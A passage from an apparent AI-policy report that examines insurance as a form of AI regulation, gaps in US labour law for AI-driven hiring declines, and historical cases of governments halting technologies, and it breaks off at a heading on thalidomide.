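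Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion, though, and one that does may lose customers to one that doesn't. In July, a Verisk vice president who helped write the forms told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. CSIS thinks AI adoption will "undoubtedly slow" if insurers exclude some or all uses of AI at the next renewals. That may be right, but there are no figures yet on how many policies contain the exclusions.

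Other insurers cap what they will pay or sell specialist cover. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured companies against declining model performance since 2018, and Armilla, a start-up backed by the Lloyd's of London market, launched AI liability cover in April 2025. In June 2026, the insurer CFC wrote AI explicitly into seven of its product lines. In a survey by the Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry research group, more than 90% of businesses wanted cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. But CSIS puts the highest limits on specialist policies at only $25 million to $50 million per customer.

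Some insurance for AI risks comes with conditions that resemble regulation. The insurer Beazley now requires customers to answer questions about how they manage their AI. AIUC publishes a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and has auditors test customers' systems against it. A business has to pass to get AIUC's policy, whatever the law requires. These requirements are new and mostly apply to companies that use AI or build products on it, so they put little direct pressure on the training of the most capable models.

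Insurers were not especially fast either. Verisk's exclusions took effect 37 months after the launch of ChatGPT, five months later than the European Union's duties for general-purpose models. But insurers can revise their rules faster than lawmakers can, because they can change policy wording at the next renewal.

### Boilers, reactors, terrorism and cyberattacks

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, is the best example of an insurer that acted before most governments. Federal law already required inspections of steamboat boilers, but most states did not require them for factory boilers. The company's engineers inspected boilers before insuring them and repeatedly afterward, spending much of its premium income on this work. Massachusetts adopted the first detailed state boiler code in 1907, after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton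 killed 58 people.

The insurer was about four decades ahead of the state code. It did not slow the spread of steam power, and probably helped it by making boilers safer and their owners' losses more predictable. But it inspected only its customers' boilers, while the Massachusetts code also covered uninsured ones. Boilers were also well suited to insurance because they exploded often enough to produce data, engineers could find the weak points, and one explosion did not set off others elsewhere.

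Nuclear power was much harder to insure. Congress opened the industry to private companies in 1954, but they were reluctant to build reactors without insurance. A government study in 1957 estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of property damage. Private insurers pooled their resources and offered $60 million of coverage per reactor, less than 1% of that damage.

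Congress responded to the shortage of private insurance by passing the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 rather than waiting. The act added $500 million in federal indemnity and limited total liability for an accident to $560 million, the sum of the private and federal coverage. Companies then built the reactors. The act was supposed to last ten years, but Congress kept renewing it and in 2024 extended it to 2065. Private insurers do inspect reactors and charge more for riskier ones, which may well have made them safer. But the shortage of insurance led the government to share the industry's risk, and left victims of a very large accident to bear some of it too.

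Terrorism insurance shows how quickly insurers can withdraw. Before the attacks of September 2001, American business policies usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers about $32.5 billion, and Trout reports that the price of each dollar of cover for O'Hare airport in Chicago then rose more than 275-fold. By early 2002, regulators in 45 states had let insurers exclude terrorism. Some lenders would not finance large buildings without the cover, and the White House said that more than $15 billion of property deals had stalled or collapsed.

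The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of November 2002 cancelled those exclusions and required insurers to offer terrorism cover again, with the federal government paying most of the losses above a threshold. Insurers had also given notice that they would cancel much of the airlines' war-risk cover, and Congress authorised a government replacement only eleven days after the attacks. The insurers' withdrawal slowed some construction for a little over a year, but its main result was a federal programme that let business continue.

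Cyber insurance is the closest match to AI insurance, because it also deals with fast-changing software and attacks that can spread to many customers at once. CSIS says the market took about 20 years to mature. Insurers have since priced the total risk fairly well. In 2017, the NotPetya malware caused about $3 billion of insured losses, but claims equaled only 32.4% of American cyber premiums that year. Claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and insurers raised their prices and required more customers to take precautions such as two-factor authentication.

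That requirement probably prevented some break-ins, but few companies went offline because they couldn't buy enough cover. CSIS calls insurance "the only regulator that operated at the speed of the technology" in this field. That claim is hard to accept in full, because the same paper says cyber insurers never developed the means of verification they needed to discipline risk rather than merely price it.

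### The dispute over regulation by insurance

Insurance can make customers less careful, because someone else will pay for the damage. Economists call this moral hazard, and insurers have to offset it before they can make anyone safer. They can make customers pay part of each loss, charge riskier customers more, carry out inspections, or refuse to pay when a customer has broken the policy's conditions.

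Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that insurers can restrain risky activity well enough to replace government safety regulation in some fields. Insurers collect information on accidents as part of their business and lose money when they misjudge a risk. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, the two note that government regulators are not paid for performance, so regulators have less reason to find out what works. In 1896, American fire insurers founded the body that writes many of the country's fire safety codes. Car insurers later set up an institute whose crash tests have influenced vehicle design for decades.

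The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that such successes are less common than enthusiasts suppose. An insurer can profit from covering a dangerous activity without making it safer, as long as it charges enough. If it pays for research into prevention, its competitors can use the findings too. To win customers, an insurer may charge too little or ask few questions. Some insurers have encouraged customers to protect themselves from lawsuits through superficial compliance or by hiding information.

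Both sides accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm but disagree about how often. The precedents suggest that insurers did most for safety when they could see the cause of a loss, had to pay for the loss, and could check whether the customer had fixed the cause. AI used in a particular business might soon meet these conditions. If a company's chatbot keeps inventing refund policies, for example, an insurer can count the claims and test the next version.

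Frontier developers mostly don't meet these conditions. An insurer has little reason to prevent a catastrophe that its policies exclude, and Trout considers it all but certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, a scholar of cybersecurity, also doubt that insurers could tell a careful developer from a careless one. Trout replies that insurers could still base premiums on a company's size and the uses of its products, which would at least make rapid expansion more expensive. Such premiums would discourage activity in general, but a developer would gain nothing by being more careful than its rivals.

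Regulation by insurance also shares the weaknesses of relying on existing law, because companies buy liability insurance to protect themselves against lawsuits. If Congress gave AI developers immunity, or imposed a ceiling that blocked state negligence suits, developers would need less insurance and insurers would have less reason to supervise them.

### Whether a refusal of cover could stop development

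Losing insurance can stop a business. In 2012, the United States and its European allies cut most tankers carrying Iranian oil off from liability insurance, and Iran's exports fell sharply. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so an uninsured tanker could not unload. CSIS uses the case to argue that for many American businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited.

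By contrast, no general law requires frontier developers to insure a model before they train or release it. They have already had to manage with little cover. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in cover for new AI risks by October 2025, although one person said that figure was too high. OpenAI was facing legal claims worth billions and discussed creating a captive, an insurer that a business sets up to cover its own risks. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both considered paying settlements with investors' money.

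Anthropic has since shown that a developer can keep operating after a large loss that insurance does not fully cover. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance did not cover the whole amount, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). For comparison, the company reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026.

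Anthropic warned in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It added that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). The company still went ahead with its plans to list. Insurers are in effect already refusing to cover an AI catastrophe, and development has continued.

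An unprofitable developer that insures itself can pay large claims only while investors keep funding it, so a frightening incident could end both its funding and its cover. Self-insurance also does little to protect the public. A single $1 trillion disaster would use up nearly all of the roughly $1.1 trillion that US property and casualty insurers together hold for unexpected losses. A captive insurer with a few billion dollars of its owner's money could not come close to paying the victims.

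Insurers may have more influence over developers' customers and buildings. A hospital or law firm that loses its cover for AI might stop using it, which would reduce developers' income. Developers could respond by promising to cover customers' losses themselves, and Sellers notes that Anthropic's filing discloses indemnities with no upper limit. Lenders also require data centres to be insured, and S&P Global expects insurers to struggle to fully cover the largest sites, which can be worth $20 billion to $30 billion each. This could delay some construction, but insurers see data centres as a major source of new business, and meeting fire and flood requirements doesn't make the models inside a building less dangerous.

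A legislature could give insurers much more power by requiring developers to buy catastrophe cover from an outside company. Trout supports a version of this and would bar captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover, because the largest developers would otherwise insure themselves. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but that the market would probably fail much above $500 million. A requirement of, say, $5 billion would then work as a pause, since no developer could legally proceed until someone agreed to sell the cover. To avoid that, Trout proposes that developers form a jointly owned insurer, with the government ready to make existing insurers share the risk if the developers don't.

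Congress would probably face heavy pressure to end such a pause. In 1976, insurers refused to cover the makers of a swine flu vaccine, who would not supply it without protection. That August, Congress made the federal government the defendant in any lawsuits, and vaccinations began in October. But relief can take much longer. The aircraft maker Cessna stopped producing small piston-engined planes in 1986 and blamed the cost of liability, although weak demand also hurt the industry. It resumed production only after Congress restricted lawsuits over older aircraft in 1994.

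Insurers could make some uses of AI slower and more expensive without waiting for Congress, but they probably can't halt frontier development while developers are free to go uninsured. They could decide how long a pause lasted only if a law first required developers to carry insurance.

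## Whether labour law can absorb job losses from AI

Governments have dealt with unemployment for generations. If existing programmes can support people who lose jobs to AI, legislators will have less reason to restrict the technology. However, American labour law mostly takes effect when an employer dismisses someone, and so far AI seems to affect employment mainly by reducing hiring.

### What sets each law in motion

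The United States has no single labour code. Federal statutes cover subjects such as minimum pay, union organising and discrimination, while states and some cities add further rules. States also run unemployment insurance within a federal framework, so benefits vary widely. In 2025, the maximum weekly benefit was $275 in Florida and more than $1,100 in Washington State.

Each law applies only after a particular event.

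| Law | Level | Event that triggers it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARN Act | Federal | A large layoff or closure at one site | 60 days' notice |
| New York's WARN Act | State | The same, at lower thresholds | 90 days' notice |
| Unemployment insurance | State, under federal rules | Job loss by someone with enough recent earnings | Weekly payments |
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Federal | Discrimination in hiring, pay or dismissal | Damages or a court order |
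| Local Law 144 | New York City | Use of an automated tool to screen candidates | A published audit and notice to candidates |

Replacing a worker with software does not by itself trigger any of these laws. In every state except Montana, an employer can by default dismiss someone for almost any reason the law does not forbid, including that software is cheaper.

Union contracts can go further. After striking for nearly five months in 2023, American film and television writers won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. But only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union, and a contract helps people who already have a job more than people looking for one.

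### Sixty days' notice

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires large employers to give workers two months' notice of factory closures and mass layoffs, but it does not prevent either. Members of Congress first proposed such a law in 1974, mainly because of factory closures, and the House rejected one version by five votes in 1985. In 1988, 14 years after the first proposal, President Reagan vetoed a trade bill that contained a notice requirement, then let a separate notice bill become law without his signature.

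The US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act generally covers employers with at least 100 full-time workers. They must give 60 days' notice of a closure in which 50 or more people at one site lose their jobs. For other layoffs, the threshold is 500 people at a site, or 50 if they make up at least a third of its workforce. A company that lays off 40 people in each of 20 offices can therefore cut 800 jobs without giving anyone notice.

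An employer that breaks the WARN Act's notice rule owes workers up to 60 days' pay and benefits, but the workers have to sue for it because the Department of Labor cannot enforce the act. In 2003, the GAO estimated that employers had given notice of only about a third of the closures and mass layoffs in 2001 that appeared to require it.

In federal layoff notices, employers have to state when the cuts will happen and whether they are permanent, but not why they are making them. The notices therefore can't show how many layoffs AI has caused.

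### What employers have told New York

In March 2025, New York became the first state to ask employers whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to their layoffs. The question is a checkbox on the state's WARN form, and an employer that ticks it has to name the technology. New York's own WARN Act covers employers with as few as 50 workers and layoffs of as few as 25, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*.

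More than 160 companies filed layoff notices in a little over a year, and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, according to the National Law Review. Yet the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 US job cuts in 2025 that employers had publicly attributed to AI.

Neither figure is a good measure. Executives who tell investors that AI let them cut staff may be making ordinary cost-cutting sound forward-looking. A company gains nothing by giving the same explanation on a government form, and could attract bad publicity. Even an honest employer may not know whether AI caused a layoff, for example if AI made a team more productive and the company then cut the team after a weak quarter.

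The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced that November, would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter. They would have to count the people they laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and the positions they left unfilled because of it, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting*. The Senate sent the bill to committee the day it was introduced. An April release from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) mentioned no progress since, and the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

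Counting unfilled positions is the bill's best idea and the hardest to carry out. A company would have to estimate how many people it would have hired without AI, and nobody could check the estimate. It would be easier to make employers report whom they hired and for what occupation, and leave the question of cause to economists. Employers already report each worker's pay to states every quarter for unemployment insurance, but most states don't ask for the worker's occupation.

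### Jobs that employers never fill

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US estimated in November 2026 that the United States had about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place", rather than losing jobs they already had (quoted in Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026)).

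A company can shrink substantially by not replacing everyone who leaves. Suppose it has 1,000 employees, 15% of its workforce quits or retires each year, and it replaces only half of those who leave. Its workforce falls by 7.5% a year, to about 790 after three years, without any layoffs. The WARN Act doesn't count people who leave voluntarily, so the company never has to file a notice.

Unemployment insurance leaves out many of the people who would have filled those jobs. To qualify, a person normally needs enough earnings over a recent twelve-month period and must have lost work through no fault of their own. A graduate who has never had a job meets neither condition. A graduate who takes café work because no office is hiring doesn't qualify either, because they are employed.

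Freelancers usually fall outside both laws as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online platform where, four months after the release of ChatGPT, writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Because these writers were not employees, their clients did not have to give them notice.

### How much of the shortfall AI caused

The Burning Glass and RAISE US researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Its size also depends heavily on the trend they compare it with. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, had earlier extended the 1.9% annual growth of 2015 to 2019 and found a shortfall of about 3 million, twice the later estimate. The two estimates seem to cover somewhat different sets of jobs, but they show how uncertain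 any count of jobs that never existed must be.

AI probably did not start the decline in white-collar employment, though it may have prolonged it. Employment in the main white-collar industries peaked in November 2022, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT that same month, so employers could hardly have reorganised their offices around it by then.

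Comparing workers in different occupations gives better evidence. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and ranks occupations by exposure to AI, which roughly means how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed 40% of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. The headline figure of 19% is how far their employment in the most exposed occupations fell short of what it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81), so it is larger than the actual fall in jobs.

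Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. Among the young, the gap came mainly from reduced hiring and was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. It widened from 15% to 19% over the last year of the data, well after interest rates had peaked. But the gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll sample. Some of the difference between exposed and unexposed occupations also predates ChatGPT. The researchers describe their results as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused, and they found no widespread job losses across the economy.

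*Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found a similar pattern in France with a milder outcome. Permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. The study put the loss at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. But fewer contracts were ending too, and companies that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment. Dismissal is much harder in France than in the United States, so strict dismissal rules are unlikely to be the main reason employers in both countries adjust through hiring.

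Canadian evidence suggests that AI has played a smaller role. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), from Statistics Canada, found that employment had generally grown regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. A later Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI had caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations had more trouble finding work, while job separations stayed about equal. But it measured that change from 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

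Studies of individual companies also disagree. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reviews research that links AI adoption to slower junior hiring, a Danish study that found no such decline, and another in which companies that adopted an AI coding assistant hired more junior software engineers.

The size of AI's effect is therefore still uncertain, and it could turn out to be small. The gap in the law exists either way. A graduate who can't find a first job gets no more from unemployment insurance when the cause is high interest rates than when it is software.

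### Rules on automated hiring

American law regulates how employers use AI to choose among applicants. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or screens candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

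The audit centres on an "impact ratio". If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7 (21 ÷ 30). The law sets no passing score, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool. However, a rejected applicant could use the figure to support a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

Few employers seem to publish audits or notices. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, which covers only tools that replace or "substantially assist" human judgement and lets each employer decide whether its tool does. An employer that decides its tool doesn't has nothing to publish, so outsiders can't distinguish it from one that is violating the law.

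City officials mostly waited for complaints and received only two complaints in the first two years, according to a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller. The city checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. Rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved, so a system that relies on complaints was likely to miss most violations.

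Illinois and California rely on liability and don't require regular audits. Since January 2026, Illinois civil rights law has forbidden employers to use AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, promotion or dismissal, even if unintended, or to use postcodes as a substitute for characteristics such as race. Employers must also tell people when they use AI for these decisions. California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply existing discrimination law to automated systems and require employers to keep the related records for four years. In California, an employer's testing for bias, or failure to test, can also count as evidence in court.

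These laws are modest, and broader ones have been harder to put into effect. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2025 California bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people, and Colorado dropped most of its AI Act before the act took effect. The European Union has postponed its rules on high-risk AI, which cover many hiring tools.

Rules against bias also don't regulate how many people a company hires. Suppose a company's software selects 10% of male applicants and 9% of female applicants, and the company then halves its hiring because AI now does junior work. The rates fall to 5% and 4.5%, but the impact ratio stays at 0.9, so the company can still pass its bias audits while hiring half as many people, or none.

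### What absorbed the China shock

In 1962 the US Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lost their jobs to a specific economic change, in this case imports. It eventually offered retraining, longer income support, help with moving, and a supplement for some older workers who took lower-paid jobs. A group of workers, or someone acting for them, had to petition the Department of Labor and show that trade had contributed importantly to their layoffs.

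The largest test came when imports from China surged. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. Places whose factories competed with Chinese goods lost more manufacturing jobs. For every extra $1,000 of import exposure per worker over a decade, government payments to individuals rose by about $58 a year per resident. Most of the increase came from programmes unrelated to trade.

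| Programme | Extra payments per resident |
|---|---|
| Medical benefits | $18 |
| Social Security retirement pensions | $10 |
| Social Security disability benefits | $8 |
| Federal income assistance, including food stamps | $7 |
| Education and training assistance | $4 |
| Unemployment insurance | $3 |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | $0.23 |

Some of these estimates are imprecise, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large for that to matter much. Disability benefits absorbed more than thirty times as much as the programme that Congress had designed for the purpose. They have a serious drawback, since few people who start receiving them ever return to work. All the payments together replaced only a small part of the earnings that households lost, which came to about $550 per adult.

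Trade Adjustment Assistance seems to have helped the people it reached, despite its small total. The economist Benjamin Hyman compared applicants whose cases went to stricter and more lenient investigators, since approval depended partly on which investigator they happened to get. Over ten years, those who got in earned about $50,000 more than those who did not, although the advantage faded. But the programme was too small and too hard to enter, and Congress let its authority to accept new groups of workers lapse in July 2022.

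Workers would probably find it harder to prove their claims under a similar programme for AI. Imports are recorded in customs and trade statistics, but software can take over part of a job without leaving any public record. If employers in New York won't tick a box to say that AI contributed to layoffs, their former workers will struggle to show that it did.

The broad programmes that absorbed the China shock require no such proof, but they suit older workers better than new ones. A 23-year-old can't draw a retirement pension and may not have worked long enough for disability benefits. Work requirements for other benefits rest on the assumption that people who look for work can find it. Most adults without dependants can receive food stamps for only three months in three years unless they work or train at least 80 hours a month. In 2025, Congress imposed a similar requirement on many adults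 in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, to start by January 2027.

### Three lags and an automatic trigger

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) divides these delays into three kinds. The paper is about robots and other machines that act in the physical world, but its categories also fit office work. Observational lag is the time until officials can reliably see how a technology is affecting work. Institutional lag runs from a verified signal to a substantive response, and distributive lag from measurable harm to the arrival of help. A speech or consultation doesn't end institutional lag, which continues until the government creates an enforceable duty, opens a formal review or provides funding.

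By that standard, the United States is still in the first lag for white-collar hiring. Economists see a signal but disagree about its cause, and the official forms record layoffs rather than reduced hiring. The second lag has arguably begun too, because Congress could fund help for young jobseekers without first settling why they are struggling. The third has not begun for new entrants, who have no dedicated programme to wait for.

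Liu would start by requiring large users of robots to report which tasks the machines perform and how workers' hours change. Crossing a set threshold would then trigger action without a new political decision. In Liu's warehouse example, a review begins if robots' operating hours rise by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fall by more than 10%. The response might be advance notice to workers or retraining that employers help pay for. A fund that employers finance in advance would support wages and retraining in the most exposed industries. Liu does not want these measures to block the use of robots.

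Since 1970, US federal law has automatically provided extra weeks of unemployment benefits in any state where the insured unemployment rate reaches 5% and is at least 20% above its average for the same period in the previous two years. But that rate counts only people who are receiving benefits, so it would barely move if companies stopped hiring graduates altogether.

A trigger for young workers would have to use employment or hiring data instead. If Congress had set one to release training money when young people's employment in exposed occupations fell 10% behind that of their peers, help would have started before July 2025, by which time the payroll data showed a 15% gap. Such a trigger also wouldn't require proof that AI was responsible. It might go off because of interest rates, which would be a tolerable mistake if it released a training grant but a serious one if it restricted the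 use of AI.

Liu calls the warehouse thresholds illustrative and accepts that companies could manipulate the figures they report. Writing the reporting rules could also take years, as it has for workplace safety standards. Funding for training is of limited use if employers have few vacancies for the people who complete it. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, would therefore spend some of the gains from AI on creating jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

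Congress has occasionally paid unemployment benefits to people without a work record. Its pandemic relief act of March 2020 covered freelancers and people whose new jobs disappeared before they could start. But Congress passed the act in an emergency, and those benefits ended in September 2021. A slow fall in hiring is unlikely to prompt a similar vote, which is the best reason to agree in advance on what would trigger benefits.

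### What local experiments can and cannot do

Supporters of state and local experiments can point to some useful results. New York State has learned, at almost no cost, that employers don't volunteer AI as a reason for layoffs. New York City has learned that an audit law achieves little if employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them. If Congress had copied the city's law in 2021, the same loophole would have existed nationwide. Illinois and California have since tried liability and record-keeping, and researchers could compare the outcomes in a few years if the states publish enough data on complaints.

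State rules also protect workers when federal policy changes. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that have a discriminatory effect but no discriminatory intent, which is how biased hiring software usually causes harm. Illinois employers are still liable for such effects under state law.

This approach works less well for hiring that never happens. A national company that recruits 500 fewer graduates doesn't cut those jobs in any particular state, so no state has an obvious claim to regulate the decision. It is also harder for a state to fund support than to regulate software, because employers can threaten to move if their taxes rise.

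Wisconsin passed the first state unemployment insurance law in 1932, but other states hesitated, partly because they feared that a payroll tax would drive employers away. In 1935, Congress taxed employers in every state and gave them a credit of up to 90% if their state had an approved programme. A state without a programme would no longer save its employers much money, and every state had a law by 1937. Today the federal tax is 6% of the first $7,000 of each worker's pay, or $420 a year, and the credit normally reduces it to $42 in states that follow the federal rules.

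Congress could use the same method for an AI adjustment fund, with a national tax on employers and a credit for states that support new entrants in whatever way they choose. Because the measure involves taxes and spending, it might qualify for budget reconciliation, which would prevent a filibuster, though the president could still veto it.

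## When governments have halted a technology

Governments sometimes halt a technology instead of absorbing its effects. Since 1970 they have cancelled an airliner, closed working nuclear reactors, withheld approval from new crops and grounded a passenger jet around the world. In each case the government already licensed the technology or paid for it, so officials had some way to stop it when concerns arose.

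Halts also differ in what they cover. A ban on certain experiments leaves existing products on sale, a ban on a product usually lets research continue, and a ban on construction lets existing plants keep running.

### Experiments on DNA and viruses

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared they might create a germ that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. Scientists raised these fears at a conference in the summer of 1973, and in July 1974 eleven researchers led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied. The pause lasted seven months, until about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions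 for riskier experiments.

No government had ordered that pause. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar precautions into guidelines in June 1976. It could cut off funding to laboratories that broke them, but it had no power over companies that didn't take its money.

A few weeks later, in July 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments because Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for them. The council later extended the moratorium. A board of local residents questioned scientists for months and recommended letting the research go ahead with some extra safeguards. The council agreed in February 1977.

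In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to extend the federal rules to private companies, and none passed. Many biologists lobbied against them, partly because newer experiments suggested that the weakened bacteria in their laboratories could hardly survive in people. NIH soon began to relax its guidelines. By 1978 Genentech, a start-up founded in 1976, had made human insulin in bacteria. The scientists' pause, which no statute required, gave people time to write rules but delayed the technology only slightly.

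"Gain-of-function" research, which gives a virus new abilities, took longer to provoke a government response. In late 2011, scientists learned that two teams had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. Flu researchers agreed to a voluntary pause that lasted about a year. The White House acted only in October 2014, nearly three years later, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. It stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function work on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. NIH told 21 projects to stop and later exempted about half of them. Funding resumed in December 2017, with an extra review for the riskiest proposals. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another funding pause.

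Withholding public money does little to halt a technology if someone else will pay for it. From 1975, the American government could fund research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF) only with the approval of an ethics board. The government let the board lapse in 1980, after which no project could be approved. The first American IVF baby was born the following year, and private clinics built an industry without federal research grants. Frontier AI developers mostly spend investors' and customers' money, so they resemble the clinics more than the virus laboratories.

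### An airliner, crops and the 737 MAX

In the 1960s the federal government agreed to pay most of the cost of developing an American supersonic airliner, which Boeing would build. An aircraft flying faster than sound produces a loud boom along the ground beneath it, and in 1967 opponents founded a national league against the boom. In March 1971 the House voted to end the funding, and the Senate agreed by 51 to 46. Boeing abandoned the project with two prototypes unfinished.

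Congress had to approve new money for the project every year, so opponents could end it by blocking the funding once. Veto points, which usually protect a technology from a halt, therefore made this project easier to stop.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, using a power over aircraft noise that Congress had given it in 1968. Britain and France finished their supersonic airliner, Concorde, but only 14 entered airline service. The ban was still in force in June 2025, when President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal it and regulate the noise instead.

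European governments halted new genetically modified crops without passing a law to do so. Each crop needed approval under European Union rules, and approvals stopped in October 1998, about two years after the first large shipments of modified American soya set off protests. In June 1999, five countries, including France and Italy, declared that they would use their combined votes, which were sufficient, to block further approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing. Once those rules were in force, the European Commission ended the pause in May 2004 by allowing imports of a modified sweetcorn.

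The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006, after the pause had ended, that the EU had caused undue delay. During the pause, farmers elsewhere nearly tripled the area they planted with modified crops, from about 28 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004. Europe kept the technology out of most of its fields but had little effect on how the technology developed in the rest of the world.

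The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is a clear case of regulators halting a technology after deaths. A MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later, using its existing power over aircraft safety. The American grounding ended 20 months later, in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software and the FAA had approved new pilot training.

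Although the FAA had the power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, it let the plane fly for more than four months after the first crash. It grounded the MAX after a second crash with similar features made a shared cause hard to dismiss. Boeing remained free to develop aircraft, including a safer version of the MAX.

### Nuclear power in California and Germany

In June 1976, California barred new nuclear plants until the state's energy commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. Four years earlier, federal officials had abandoned a plan to bury the waste in a Kansas salt mine. The legislature passed the law days before voters rejected a harsher ballot measure by about two to one.

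California's 1976 moratorium on new nuclear plants exempted reactors already under construction, and several of them opened in the 1980s. The Supreme Court upheld the moratorium in 1983 on economic grounds, because utilities might have had to shut their reactors early if the waste had nowhere to go.

The moratorium was formally a pause, but half a century later the condition for ending it is still unmet because the United States has no permanent disposal site. MIRI's proposed AI pause could easily last as long.

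Germany went further and closed reactors that were already running. A government of Social Democrats and Greens negotiated a phase-out with the industry and put it into law in 2002, sixteen years after the Chernobyl disaster. The law banned new plants and limited how much more electricity the old ones could produce. In 2010, Angela Merkel's government allowed the reactors to run longer. Within four days of the accident at Fukushima, Japan, in March 2011, Merkel announced that the oldest reactors would shut for three months. In June, parliament voted 513 to 79 to close all seventeen by the end of 2022. Officials kept the last three open until April 2023 because Russia had cut gas supplies.

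Germany's nuclear phase-out is the strongest counterexample to the claim that legislatures don't halt profitable private industries, but it was slow and expensive. Twenty-one years passed between the first exit law and the last closure, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion in compensation. In 2013, a court also ruled that the state of Hesse had acted unlawfully when it rushed to shut the Biblis plant for the three-month moratorium, partly because officials hadn't properly consulted the owner.

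### How thalidomide reversed the default

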